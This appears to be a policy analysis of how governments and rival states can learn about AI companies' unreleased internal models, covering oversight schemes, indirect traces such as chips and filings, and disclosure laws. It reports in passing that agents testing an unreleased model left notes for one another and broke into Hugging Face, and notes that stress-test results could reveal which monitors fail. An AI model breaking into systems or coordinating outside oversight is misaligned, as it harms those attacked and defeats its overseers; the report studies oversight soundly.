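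China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, are binding, but they cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A Chinese developer can therefore use a model internally without the security assessment and registration that many public chatbots need.

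The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, was testing companies' models before launch, sometimes at their offices. These tests concentrated on politically sensitive answers, so officials could learn little from them about how good a model was at hacking or AI research. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 gives the state much broader power, because it obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. Beijing could probably find out what its companies have, but there is little public evidence that it routinely does.

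| Arrangement | What prompts a look | Who sees the model | A model that will never be released |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | The company's choice, usually ahead of a public release | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies | Possibly covered; CAISI had tested some unreleased models by May 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | High cyber capability, then a planned release | Federal agencies | The NSA can designate it, but the 30-day review never starts |
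| August framework | The company's choice to submit a closed model near release | Officials from several agencies | Apparently not covered |
| NSA's stated wish | The agency's own interest | The NSA | Covered if "all" is literal; no confirmed case |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreement with the company | The institute's staff | No known duty to share it |
| China's 2023 measures | An offer to the mainland public | Regulators | Exempt |

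### What ignorance costs a government

A government that doesn't know what its companies have can't reassure a rival about it. Suppose that Beijing asks Washington whether any American company has a model that could disable Chinese air defences, and that officials honestly reply that they know of none. How much this should calm Beijing depends on how likely officials were to know. Let *p* be the probability that Beijing gave to such a model before asking, and *q* the probability that American officials would know about the model if it existed. If Beijing trusts them to answer honestly, the probability after the denial is

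*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

In an invented example, *p* is 30 percent. If officials would almost certainly have known (*q* = 0.9), the denial lowers Beijing's estimate to about 4 percent. If they see only the few models that companies choose to show them (*q* = 0.2), it lowers the estimate only to about 26 percent. A sincere denial from an uninformed government is therefore weak evidence.

The denial may also turn out to be false. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face breach back to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another, according to Nolan's summary of their talk. The break-in came in July. If the agents had entered a foreign ministry's network instead, the ministry might have complained to Washington before OpenAI understood what had happened. American officials who had never heard of the model could have denied everything in good faith.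 Once the truth came out, the ministry could not easily have told that mistake from a lie, and would have had reason to doubt the next denial. The August framework does little to prevent this. Axios found that it has no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release, though companies may tell officials privately.

If a government doesn't know about a result, the company also gets to decide whether to reveal it. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three days after finding it. A government that first hears of such a result on the company's website has had no chance to ask for a delay, warn an ally or tell a rival in advance. If the company stays silent, officials who don't know about the result can't weigh the military value of secrecy against the danger of alarming anyone.

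### When the government knows and says nothing

A government that finds out as much as it can about a company's models takes on a risk. If officials know about a model and keep quiet, the company's secret becomes the state's. A rival that discovers the model will ask what the government was planning to do with it. If officials had not known, the rival might have thought the company was only protecting its next product.

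American officials have already given rivals grounds for this suspicion. According to VandeHei, the government and the companies kept the warnings about encryption private for months. The NSA is now considering security clearances for such research and a first look at the findings, according to Reuters reporting cited in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). Chinese officials can also read Kosiba's remark about "all the models" alongside reports that his agency has tried using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. They would be unwise to treat any unreleased American model as purely commercial.

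Knowledge also makes it harder for a government to disclaim responsibility. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. States disagree about how far that duty applies to cyber operations, but a government that knew a company's model was breaking into foreign computers would have a weaker defence than one that did not know.

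Secrecy of this kind can cancel the benefit of being better informed. Suppose that officials who know about a dangerous model would admit it with probability *h* and otherwise deny it. Then *qh* replaces *q* in the formula. If American officials would almost certainly know (*q* = 0.9) but Beijing expects them to admit it only one time in five (*h* = 0.2), a denial lowers Beijing's estimate from 30 percent to 26 percent. A denial from an honest government that knew very little would lower it by about as much.

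It therefore matters which agency inspects the models. VandeHei argues that only the NSA has the skills and staff to test the top models and deal with an encryption crisis. Representative Lori Trahan, who has proposed a civilian-led system, told Fortune that oversight should sit in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Her point was about democratic accountability, but it also applies to foreign governments, which have little reason to believe an assurance from an agency whose job includes breaking into their networks. Assurances from CAISI would be more credible, provided that companies show it their internal models and the White House lets it publish.

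## What can outsiders infer about a model they cannot see?

A foreign government that doubts an official denial cannot test the hidden model, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a new power line, a change in a company's spending or a remark by an employee.

Most of these traces concern the inputs to a model, which are far easier to see than what the model can do. A company would struggle to hide the buildings, electricity, cooling and money that a hundred thousand chips need, but the trained model is a set of numbers that fits on a few servers. The amount of computing used to train a model also doesn't determine how good it is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train the weaker GPT-4.5.

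| Trace | What it measures | When outsiders see it | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Computing that a country will soon have | Around the time the chips start work | Ordinary cloud services |
| Data centres and power use | The most computing a site can run | Months or years before the site opens | Customers, or another tenant |
| Split between research and customers | The priority a company gives to research | Often half a year late or more | Fewer customers, or cheaper ways to serve them |
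| Hiring | Work a company plans to do | Usually before the work starts | Growth or staff turnover |
| A halt in publication | How sensitive a subject has become | Months late, because silence takes time to notice | Trade secrets, or no results |
| Pace and price of releases | What a company is willing to sell | At once, though staff may have had the model for months | Competition or safety checks |
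| Unexplained scientific results | The least that somebody's tools can do | Days to months after the discovery | Good researchers using public models |
| Financial filings | Spending, revenue and contracts | One to ten months late | A growing business |
| Employee statements | Capability, at first hand | Weeks or months late | Fear, ambition or salesmanship |

### Chips, buildings and electricity

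The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Sales don't show who will use the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies that have many other customers. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers together probably used less than half. A jump in a country's chip purchases may therefore have little to do with its frontier models.

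To go from national totals to a single company, outsiders need indirect evidence. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its computing over time in terms of electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into a number of chips. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing six weeks to six months between a chip's sale and its first use. It expresses the total in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, and estimates 1.74 million for the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

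Anthropic's computing capacity is harder to estimate. The main evidence is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. The mismatch may be because Anthropic's growth came late in the year, its chips were cheaper, or the two companies count differently. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100s, with a range of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

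These estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) appeared in September but describes the previous December. OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the two years before that December. If it kept growing at that rate, it had nearly tripled again by the time the estimate was published.

Buildings give earlier warning. Satellite photographs show cleared land, then roofs, then the cooling units and backup generators that distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and work back to the power of the computers inside:

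computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Most estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and it once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook one type of cooling for another.

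On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online, so a Chinese analyst can learn about American sites from public sources more easily than an American analyst can learn about Chinese ones. Even if analysts knew a site's exact size, they often couldn't tell which company uses it or how much of it that company uses.

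Electricity use can reveal a site that looks like an ordinary building if the site is big enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a thousand would draw only about 1.3 megawatts. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), small data centres have no power signature that distinguishes them from large hospitals, hotels or cold-storage warehouses. A thousand chips are enough to run a frontier model, though far too few to train one.

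A power meter also can't show which model is running. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its own staff's work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, as OpenAI disclosed a month later in *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers moved chips to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Epoch AI estimates that data centres normally average 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so a rival watching the electricity supply would have had no reason to think anything had changed.

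### Research is quieter than a public service

How a company splits its computing between research and customers should be more revealing, since it shows what the company thinks its chips are best used for. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training, according to Epoch AI, and $1.8 billion on serving customers, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Research and training took nearly three-quarters of the total. In 2025 the split was roughly even, as ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products grew.

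Anthropic seems to have gone the other way. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, or 40 percent of the total for customers. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on computing, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the customers' share at less than a third. The two shares come from different kinds of accounts, so the shift may be smaller than it looks.

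Even if the shift was real, Anthropic may have been serving customers more efficiently rather than hiding a better model. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do almost 1.8 times as much of this work. A company can then serve the same customers with fewer chips and give the rest to its researchers. Research spending is also a poor guide to any particular model. The final training runs of released models took only 9.6 percent of the research computing budget at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, also Chinese. Most of the money went on experiments and other work.

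Internal use of a finished model is even harder to spot. OpenAI's products have around a billion users, who notice when a model changes, post its answers, compare prices and complain about outages. A model used only by researchers has a few hundred or a few thousand users, all of whom work for the company that wants to keep it secret.

Internal use needn't take much computing either. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using coding agents worth more than $600 a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth. If, hypothetically, 1,000 researchers averaged $2,000 a day, the total would be $730 million a year, or about 1.5 percent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. A share that small would not be visible in satellite photographs. But research agents may become harder to hide. Epoch AI found in October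 that this spending had recently been doubling about every month, and six more doublings would bring the hypothetical $730 million close to the company's whole computing budget.

### Jobs, silence and prices

Companies have to tell applicants what a job involves, so their job postings reveal plans they would otherwise keep private. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) used postings to study companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose strategies Western observers infer mostly from technical papers and news reports.

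Job postings are most useful for spotting a new line of business. Epoch AI could tell from OpenAI's postings that the company was investing heavily in a consumer device, but found it difficult to judge whether other jobs were for a new product or an existing one. Job postings may also become misleading as AI takes over research, because a drop in research postings could mean that a company's models are doing more of the work or that the company is short of money.

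A halt in publication has revealed a secret programme before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. He could infer this because physicists had published freely until then. Frontier AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so further silence is less noticeable. It would stand out more in mathematics, where OpenAI and Anthropic have been announcing results every few weeks. In cryptography, a lack of new papers would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the companies had complied with the administration's reported request for a pause or that they had found something too dangerous to publish.

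Everyone sees releases and prices at the same time, but these mostly reflect commercial decisions. A long gap between releases might mean that a company is keeping its best work inside, that training failed, or that safety tests took longer than planned, as when OpenAI delayed Astra. A sudden price cut might come from an unannounced efficiency gain or from competition. Anthropic told investors that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts had cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, thinks rivals' price cuts may be the reason. In a crowded market, competition is a more likely explanation than a hidden efficiency gain.

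### Results, accounts and insiders

A scientific result is the only trace on the list that can demonstrate a model's capability to people who have never used it. If a company publishes a proof that no public model can produce, outsiders know that the company has either a better model or very good mathematicians. OpenAI and Anthropic said which of their autumn proofs came from unreleased models. A result that appears with no account of how it was obtained is much weaker evidence. Buckmaster and Alpöge got far with tools that were mostly commercially available, and AI is now common in ordinary mathematics. According to Epoch AI, 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using it in August, up from 4 percent in April. A surprising paper from an unknown group is therefore more likely to come from a model anyone can subscribe to than from a secret one.

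Financial filings are more reliable than most company statements because there are legal penalties for misleading investors. On 2 November, Anthropic published its results for July to September, which showed that operating expenses had risen from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in three months. The company blamed an operating loss mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals. An investor would see a company struggling to keep up with demand, but a suspicious intelligence officer could conclude from the same accounts that it was rushing to finish something.

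Large sums in filings are also less exact than they look. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) was based on Anthropic's first filing, from which Downing counted $800 billion in chip contracts. The amended version, a week later, gave $895.4 billion for all spending commitments. The totals presumably cover different things, but a rival who read only one of the articles could be off by more than $300 billion.

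Outsiders can sometimes learn more from the text of a company's filing than from its financial figures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve itself, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to competitors if it fails to do so. A rival can learn from this what Anthropic is trying to do, but not how close it is, and a company selling shares has a strong incentive to sound ambitious.

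Employees know how good the hidden models are, but they can rarely give specifics without losing their jobs. The insiders who spoke to Axios in November gave no test results. Official disclosures are more exact and can include facts that no outsider could work out from chips or buildings, though the company chooses what goes into them. OpenAI reported on 6 September that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work, and that before June the agents had worked less than the humans. It also said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

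The same disclosure included a chart of researchers' spending on agents, which rose steeply from late July. On the day the chart appeared, Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, guessed that the rise began when staff first got access to the model later released as Astra. His guess fits OpenAI's account of the internal rollout. But spending kept climbing after 7 August, when the company tightened its restrictions on Astra, so other models or new ways of working probably contributed. Willison made this clever inference three days after Astra's release, from data that OpenAI had chosen to publish.

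### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far a single trace should move an estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival thinks the hidden lead is 3, 9 or 18 months, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an average of 6.3 months. It then learns that a leading developer has moved computing from customers to research. Because a better internal model makes research more rewarding, the rival thinks a developer would do this with probability 0.2 if the lead were 3 months, 0.5 if it were 9 and 0.8 if it were 18.

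To update, the rival multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing the shift in that case. This gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.08, which add to 0.35. Dividing each product by 0.35 gives new probabilities of about 0.34, 0.43 and 0.23. The average lead rises to 9.0 months, and the chance of an 18-month lead more than doubles.

The developer may have run short of customers, in which case it would move idle chips to research with a probability of, say, 0.9, whatever its lead. If the rival thinks a shortage is 50% likely, the chance of seeing the shift with a 3-month lead becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The other two chances become 0.70 and 0.85.

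| Hidden lead | Before the sign | After it, with no shortage possible | After it, if a shortage is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 9 months | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 18 months | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Average | 6.3 months | 9.0 months | 7.1 months |

The three chances are now much closer together, so the sign is weaker evidence of whether the lead is short or long. If the rival knew for certain that customers had left, all three chances would be 0.9 and its estimate would stay at 6.3 months.

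Such a shortage of demand was not very likely across the industry in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry could not buy enough computing to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing three- to fourfold. A single company could still lose customers, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth did slow from 144 to 47 percent. But a company with idle chips would be unlikely to pay extra for short-term computing, as Anthropic did. If the rival puts the chance of a shortage at one in ten, the probabilities become 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and the average is 8.4 months.

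The rival could easily go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. If it reads about the shift in a financial filing, then hears of it from an employee and repeats the first calculation as if this were a new sign, its estimate jumps from 9.0 to 11.7 months, although it has learned almost nothing. If the rival could be sure of seeing any such shift and saw none, its estimate would drop to 4.8 months. In practice, the split becomes public so late that the absence of a shift in the latest accounts is weak evidence about this month.

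The bigger weakness is that analysts have to assume the likelihoods, because nobody has a record of past hidden leads from which to calculate how often developers move chips to research. Two competent analysts could disagree by months about the length of a lead, mostly because they assumed different likelihoods.

### Arnold's four problems, a year later

The threat of sabotage under MAIM can deter rival states only if each can see how far the other has got. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they can't do this reliably. He worried that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, or that they might miss a powerful new design.

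The first problem Arnold raises is that chips, computing and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms, model designs and use of data can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with considerably less money and far less infrastructure than American companies needed for comparable models. Financial markets fell sharply, and Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised".

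The case supports him, though less strongly than it first seems to. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024, and in December it published a paper on the underlying model that included the low cost of its final training run. Analysts who followed the company closely had public warning, so at least part of the failure was inattention. With a hidden model, they would not have had even that much notice.

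The evidence from 2026 supports this part of his argument better. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, about 23 times the $216 million that Epoch AI gives for Z.ai. Yet in October 2026, Z.ai's best downloadable model was only six to seven months behind the best closed models on sale when compared on cyber capability. Z.ai may have gained a lot from studying published work and other companies' models, another reason spending is a bad measure of a lead. Among the leaders, OpenAI probably had about one and a half times as much computing as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but the two refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of each other. Outsiders can use inputs such as spending and computing to identify which companies are likely to be near the frontier, but these are much less useful for ranking the companies or estimating the gaps between them in months.

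Arnold's second concern is that a breakthrough may be over before a rival has understood it. In mathematics, outsiders did better in 2026 than he feared, because the companies wanted credit for the autumn's biggest results and soon announced them. But outsiders depend on slower evidence for anything a company doesn't want to announce. In under three months, OpenAI's agents went from doing less work than its researchers to doing three times as much, while Epoch AI's estimate of the company's computing took nine months to appear.

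Arnold also expected development to spread across so many companies and sites that intelligence services could not watch them all. So far this looks only half right. The largest sites keep getting larger, which makes the biggest projects easier to find. Their record power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But developers are renting computing capacity from more companies. Anthropic mainly used Amazon and Google in 2025, then added CoreWeave and SpaceX, which develops competing models. An analyst can therefore measure a data center from satellite images and still not know whose model it runs.

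Arnold's remaining problem is that watching a rival closely means spying, which can provoke a crisis and lets the spy copy what it finds. Secrecy makes this worse, and Arnold expects states to add disinformation that plays down their progress. Capability would be easier to understate than computing power, because a company can keep quiet about a model but can't easily disguise a gigawatt of cooling equipment. The public record can't show how much spying took place in 2026, because successful spying stays secret. But a rival could learn a surprising amount without spying, from company posts, filings, satellite photographs and employees who talked to journalists. If developers stopped publishing such details, a worried rival would have more reason to spy.

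## Do disclosure laws show rivals how far a country has come?

Current disclosure laws show rivals very little about a country's progress. California and the EU already make developers report some details about the models they use internally, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. But the information developers must publish is mostly about safeguards, and the more revealing reports go to officials in confidence. A rival will still learn more about how good an unreleased American model is from companies' own announcements than from the public documents the law requires.

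### What developers must report

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) came first, and the other two states copied much of it. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control. The framework must cover risks from internal use and how the developer protects unreleased models from theft.

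The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries, and the public can't request them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. As passed, the law requires a public report on a particular model only when the company makes that model available to a third party. A company can therefore comply without telling the public that an internal model exists.

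New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same quarterly summary, but developers need the state's agreement to use a different schedule. The governor signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must also file a statement that lists their owners, addresses and contacts, but not their models.

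Illinois followed in July, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds an annual independent audit from 2028. Auditors get access to whatever they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but the company can make them read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report.

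The EU's rules give a regulator the most information. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Before putting such a model on the EU market, a signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that describes how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. The report must also outline the techniques the company plans to use over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ in capability from its current ones. In a separate framework, the company estimates when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any it has now. The AI Office can therefore learn something about unreleased models from the documents a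 company submits to sell a product.

| Rules | In force | What officials receive about internal use | Who receives it | What the public sees | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Risk summary, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Framework; a report when a model is released | From published documents: trade secrets and anything that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
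| New York, RAISE | January 2027 | Risk summary, normally every three months; serious incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Risk summary, normally every three months; serious incidents within 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency; incidents also go to the attorney general | As in California, plus a redacted audit | As in California |
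| EU AI Act and Code | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Internal uses and six-month plans, in the report on a model for sale; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The AI Office | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | From the AI Office's copy: only what national security law requires. From public summaries: commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can demand information and access to models.

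Redactions can also be informative. In the three states, a company that cuts something from a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. If a company said it had cut material from a passage on hacking for national security reasons, a foreign analyst would know to investigate its work in that area. In the EU, American secrecy law could keep the same passage out of the AI Office's copy, so a spy in Brussels might learn much about research plans but very little about weapons.

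The state laws also don't require developers to disclose some of what a rival would most like to know. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", so a company does not have to report the risks of a model that the NSA lawfully uses to break into foreign networks. The theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. If Chinese spies copied an internal model, its developer might not have to tell California, but the Code would require it to report the theft to the AI Office within five days.

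### The same gaps frustrate regulators and spies

Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and EU rules with a 2025 federal bill and found that internal models could escape all of them. One reason is vague wording. The state laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the word. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes that SB 53 doesn't define "internal use" either, and suggests that it may refer to updating or modifying a model. On that reading, a developer could use a model for AI research for months without the model appearing in a summary.

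The EU's AI Act has a similar problem because it refers to general-purpose models placed on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internal models are covered anyway, because a company normally has to build a model into a larger system before its staff can use it, and the Act's preamble treats that as placing the model on the market. But for a model with no outside users, they expect that officials would mainly receive the company's general framework and any incident reports, not the detailed Model Report.

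Internal models also change faster than companies have to report on them. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then spends February retraining it and connecting it to new tools. By March the model's abilities may be quite different, though the company may have judged each change too small to report. OpenAI's experience suggests this is realistic. Its agents overtook its human researchers in less than one reporting period, so a spy who stole the previous quarter's summary would have missed the whole change.

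The regulators' biggest difficulty is that they know only what companies tell them. They receive summaries rather than test data, and no independent body has to check those summaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes enforcement for depending on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. The federal bill would have let officials demand code, training data and even model weights, but they would first have had to know which company to ask.

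Kwon and Casper suggest that companies could also send regulators the underlying test data and methods. That would make the reports much easier to check, but also much more valuable to steal. They answer this concern by noting that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already protect confidential information. Such legal protections work well against commercial competitors, who can be sued, but a foreign intelligence service has no reason to respect them.

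### Fifteen questions, read by a rival

The laws specify very little about what a summary should contain, so Charnock and colleagues wrote fifteen questions for developers to answer. They grouped the questions under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, which suits a regulator. A foreign analyst would care more about whether an answer reveals how good the model is, how the company works, or only how the company keeps the model under control.

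| What the answer mainly reveals | What the developer would disclose | Category in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Level of capability | Scores on tests of coding and AI research; differences from public models in areas such as hacking; how long models work without human steering | Capabilities and usage |
| Methods | How internal models are related to public ones; the share of internal computing they use; the tasks they do; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Capabilities and usage |
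| Safeguards only | Protections in place; stress tests of those protections; scores on misalignment tests; prohibited uses; rules for staff; behaviour the company watches for; how it reviews its practices; who has access | Safety mitigations and governance |

A rival would learn almost nothing about the size of a country's lead from eight of the fifteen answers. But sorting the answers takes judgement, and some fit in more than one row. For example, the share of training changes that humans review is a fact about methods, but if it fell from nearly all to almost none, an analyst would conclude that the company's models could now do the work alone.

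A rival would gain most from learning how a company's internal models differ from its public ones. A foreign government can already test the public models, so it would need only this answer to estimate what the internal ones can do. Charnock and colleagues include this among the four questions they would ask first, because they think it would bring a large benefit and burden companies little. They considered leaks to commercial competitors and to attackers looking for weak safeguards, but did not discuss a foreign government trying to measure a national lead. They propose publishing only high-level summaries and keeping the details confidential. That would be enough for most questions, but for this one even a single public sentence about a "step change" in hacking ability could alarm a rival.

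The answers about safeguards could also help someone steal or damage a model, even though they don't help anyone estimate the lead. If a company states roughly how many employees can use a model and how senior they are, a spy learns how many people might be worth recruiting. A saboteur could learn from stress test results which monitoring systems fail.

The timing of a report can also reveal information. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report every 90 days or whenever their internal use changes significantly, whichever is sooner. If reports went out early only after a major change, a rival who saw an early report would know roughly when the change happened, even if the company had redacted every line. A fixed schedule would avoid this, but regulators would wait longer for important news.

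### What Anthropic revealed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview shows what an analyst can learn from a real document. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic gave the fourfold productivity figure there and said that staff had used the model widely in the later stages of its development. The model's system card gave detailed test scores and described a large jump in cyber capability. The scores, the jump and the productivity figure are information about capability, the model's use in its own development is information about methods, and the 24-hour review before its internal release was a safeguard.

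Anthropic judged that the model had not even doubled the pace of progress, but an analyst could misread the productivity figure as a fourfold speedup. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples in a year, a fourfold speedup would triple it in three months, while a speedup of less than twofold would multiply it by less than 3^0.5, or about 1.7. Anthropic's judgment is therefore much more reassuring than the productivity figure, but a rival has to take Anthropic's word for it.

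SB 53 requires neither statement. Once Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with outside partners, the law required it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, but not to report how productive its staff have become. Anthropic disclosed more because it had promised in its safety policy to publish risk reports covering internal models that pose greater risks than its public ones. Rivals therefore got the most revealing information through a voluntary commitment, which the company could withdraw.

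### California's first year

Outsiders can't easily judge how well SB 53 has worked, because the quarterly summaries are secret. A November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), treated the law as still at an early stage. Basic questions were open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

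The law is meant to let companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues call it a critical first step, but write that California still has to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. So far, company disclosure has worked better than government checking, and anyone who stole California's files would mostly find what companies had chosen to write about themselves. Singer and colleagues know the subject closely but may not be completely detached from it, since one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

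From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on serious incidents, with the companies' names removed. But only a few companies train models this large, so a foreign analyst could probably guess which one was responsible for an unusual incident.

Voluntary arrangements have produced better checks on internal models. In May 2026 METR published a comparison of the risks from internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, all four companies had let METR work with the strongest models they used internally. The Office of Emergency Services has no legal right to examine the models themselves, as METR could.

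### Do the files help a rival or calm it?

The strongest argument against disclosure is the risk of theft, because every regulator that holds a report is another place to steal it from. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management admitted that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had stolen records on about 21.5 million people. Suppose each of the three state offices has an independent 10 percent chance of a successful break-in each year. The chance of at least one break-in in a year is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A state emergency agency may also be easier to break into than an AI company that spends heavily on security.

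Some of these files would be more useful to a thief than others. A state summary might say that an internal model poses an acceptable risk of helping with a cyberattack, which is less informative than much of what OpenAI and Anthropic put on their websites. The Model Reports in Brussels are more tempting because they contain six-month plans and describe future models. Even so, a capable intelligence service would rather have the model itself, and Kwon and Casper expect states to make internal models a priority target. The regulator's copy adds little for a service that can already get into the company, but it may be the best information that a service without such access will ever get. The danger from the state summaries looks small, while the EU's files deserve protection close to what the companies give their own plans.

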